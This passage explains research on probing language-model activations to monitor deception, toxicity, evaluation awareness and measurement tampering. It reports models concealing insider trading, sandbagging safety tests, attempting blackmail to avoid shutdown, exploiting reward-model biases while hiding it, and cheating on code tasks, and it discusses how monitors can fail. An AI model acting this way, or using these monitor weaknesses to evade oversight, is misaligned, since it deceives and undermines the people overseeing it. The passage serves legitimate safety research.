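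Even that probe might track the instruction rather than the coming answer. Gemma still gave the factually correct answer 40 percent of the time under the deceptive instruction, and researchers can use these cases to test which one the probe tracks. The probe should agree with the model's actual reply in these cases only if it tracks the coming answer.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) separated truth from the coming answer by training models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without the name could usually still recover the correct answer when it was present, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89 percent of the difference in AUC between the two contexts. In these models, the middle layers evidently tracked the correct answer while the output followed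 the trained error. The result may not extend to models that learn to deceive in some other way, since the brief extra training could have changed only the last steps of processing.

A monitor also has to work on longer and more realistic texts. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest behaviour by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then tested the probes on transcripts in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses.

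The researchers considered this insufficient for a robust defence. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, the monitor would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive responses in a million, but it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

High accuracy on such transcripts doesn't establish what the probe detects either. A response that conceals a crime often contains reasoning about concealment, so the probe might respond to the topic rather than the deception. One control is to have the model write honestly about fraud, such as by summarizing a court case. Another is to show the model a deceptive response quoted from somebody else. If the probe responds just as strongly in these cases, it is detecting the text's content rather than the model's own deception.

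### Toxicity in the prompt and in the reply

Research on toxic language has gone further in separating the input from the output. Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, in *Aligned Probing*, had models continue 22,000 text fragments, 25 times each, and used a standard tool to rate the toxicity of every fragment and continuation. They then trained four kinds of linear probe:

| Activations | What the probe predicts |
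|---|---|
| At the fragment | Toxicity of the fragment |
| At the fragment | Highest toxicity among the continuations |
| At the continuation | Toxicity of the fragment |
| At the continuation | Toxicity of the continuation |

Averaged over six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, information about toxicity peaked in the first third of the layers and then declined. Earlier work, which translated activations into words from the vocabulary, had placed toxicity in the upper layers. As with other properties, the stage identified depended on the method used to read the activations.

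Toxic fragments tend to have toxic continuations, so the probe in the second row could predict the model's behaviour reasonably well from the fragment alone. To show that it tracks the coming text, the probe would have to distinguish equally toxic fragments with different continuations.

Waldis and colleagues found that the less toxic models encoded more information about the toxicity of their input, and their interventions suggest that this information helps a model avoid toxic replies. A monitor that blocks toxic replies should therefore not simply look for a strong signal of toxicity in the prompt, since a model with that signal may be about to give a non-toxic reply.

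### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could separate test prompts from prompts in real use. The probes also classified existing safety tests correctly, which suggests that those tests contain features that identify them as tests.

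A probe meant to separate tests from real use could be tracking format instead. Many tests are multiple-choice, while chatbot users write informally. *Decodability is Not Causality* cites work by Sahoo and colleagues (2026) in which highly accurate probes turned out to rely on the format of a task. To check for this, we could rewrite test questions as casual messages and real requests as exam questions. If the probe tracks format, it will mislabel most of the rewritten prompts. If it still separates tests from real use, format alone can't explain its success, though the content of the tests might.

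Anthropic's researchers went beyond probes in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company and gave it access to the staff's emails, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Early in the prompt, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the lens's directions for these and related words, including "benchmark" and "simulation", from the workspace layers at every position.

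| | Without removal | With removal |
|---|---|---|
| States in its reasoning that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The fall in the first row partly follows from the method, because each removed direction makes the model more likely to say a particular word. The second row is more informative because none of these words is about blackmail, yet removing the directions changed whether the model attempted it. This suggests that the model's recognition of the test had helped to prevent blackmail, and that the removed directions carried at least part of that recognition.

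Words like "experiment" and "scenario" also have ordinary uses, so the removal may have damaged other reasoning. Removing the directions for an equal number of unrelated words that are just as active in the same prompts would tell these explanations apart. If blackmail increased by as much, general damage would be the better explanation. The 180 runs also come from only six versions of the prompt. In most runs with the directions removed, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons, so awareness of the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

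### Assessments that are neither in the text nor in the answer

A lens readout of "fake" could still be an echo of the text or a preview of what the model will write. Other examples from the same study separate these possibilities better:

- **A fabricated search result.** An auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 false search results about Anthropic. While the model read them, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", and the model's reply left the results out altogether. The readout therefore reflected an assessment that the model did not state in its reply.
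- **An overdose.** A user mentions having taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and says that the pain is gone. At the word "is", the lens showed "safe" for the lower dose and "dangerous" for the higher one. The word is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the model's processing of the dose. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model showed neither word there.
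- **An unwanted choice.** The researchers wrote the start of Claude's answer for it, so that it chose an option it had earlier rejected. The lens then showed "BUT". In 88 percent of cases, the model nevertheless went on to argue for the option, so "BUT" was not a preview of its reply.

In the overdose example, "dangerous" might still be an early step toward writing a warning. The unwanted choice is the clearest case because the text and the continuation both supported the option, while the readout suggested an objection.

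A readout that tracks a model's lasting disposition is less useful for flagging individual replies. One model had been trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers and to hide this from users. The lens showed "reward" or "bias" at the start of its replies even to "What is 17 times 23?", where there was nothing to exploit. Neither word appeared in a model without this training. An auditor could use the readout to choose which model to investigate, but a monitor could not use it to decide which reply to block.

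A similar readout appeared in a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. After the model had read documents about cheating, but before it had practiced cheating on the tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already common in the readout at the start of its replies to ordinary requests for code. It is therefore unclear whether the words reflected an intention or only what the model had read.

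### The diamond and the camera

For a model that predicts sensor readings, the choice of stage determines whether we count the model as responding to the world or to the instruments. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine a vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor receives a plan for operating the vault's machinery and predicts what a camera will show. The owners want a plan that keeps the diamond safe, but a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the predicted video would still appear to show the diamond in place.

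The predictor might have to represent the theft in order to predict the video correctly. The owners therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can check its answers only when they know what happened. Two very different reporters would do equally well on such examples:

| What happens | Camera shows a diamond | Reporter that tracks the diamond | Reporter that tracks what a person would conclude |
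|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays, camera works | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Thief takes it, camera works | No | "No" | "No" |
| Thief takes it, picture in front of camera | Yes | "No" | "Yes" |

The last case is the one that matters, but the owners can't include it in the training data if the trick fools them too. This is a practical form of the distality problem, because the diamond is further back in the causal chain than the image, and the reporter's answers fit both on the training examples.

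One might look for the diamond at an earlier stage of the predictor. If the network first works out what happens in the vault and then what the camera shows, a reporter that reads only the earlier stage would seem unable to track the video. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing the reporter for relying on later parts of the computation, but explain that this might fail because the predictor calculates the video from the earlier state, and a powerful enough reporter could do the same. It could then answer as a person watching the video would. Limiting the reporter would make this harder, but might also prevent it from finding the diamond.

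Roger and colleagues (2023) turned the problem into experiments in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four collections of texts, each with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In one collection, the outcome is that a computer program works correctly, and the measurements are tests of the program. They trained a language model to predict the measurements. The task was then to tell which examples with all-positive measurements were real successes and which were cases where something had tampered with the measurements.

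The researchers could also use trusted examples, which were known to contain no tampering. A probe trained only on trusted examples has the same weakness as the reporter. The outcome and the measurements always agree in these examples, so the probe could learn either one.

Failed tampering can help researchers detect successful tampering. Suppose three sensors guard a diamond, and a thief has an 80 percent chance of fooling each one, independently of the others. All three are fooled in about 51 percent of thefts (0.8³) and none in about 1 percent. In the remaining 48 percent the sensors disagree, and if they normally agree, the disagreement reveals the tampering. A probe can then learn what the activations in these cases have in common, and a researcher can apply it to cases where all the sensors show a diamond.

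Techniques in the study did better than simple baselines on most of the collections but remained below the best achievable performance. The approach based on failed attempts assumes that successful and failed tampering look similar inside the network. It has no failed attempts to learn from if a thief always fools every sensor, and it might miss a thief whose successful attempts use a different method from the failed ones.
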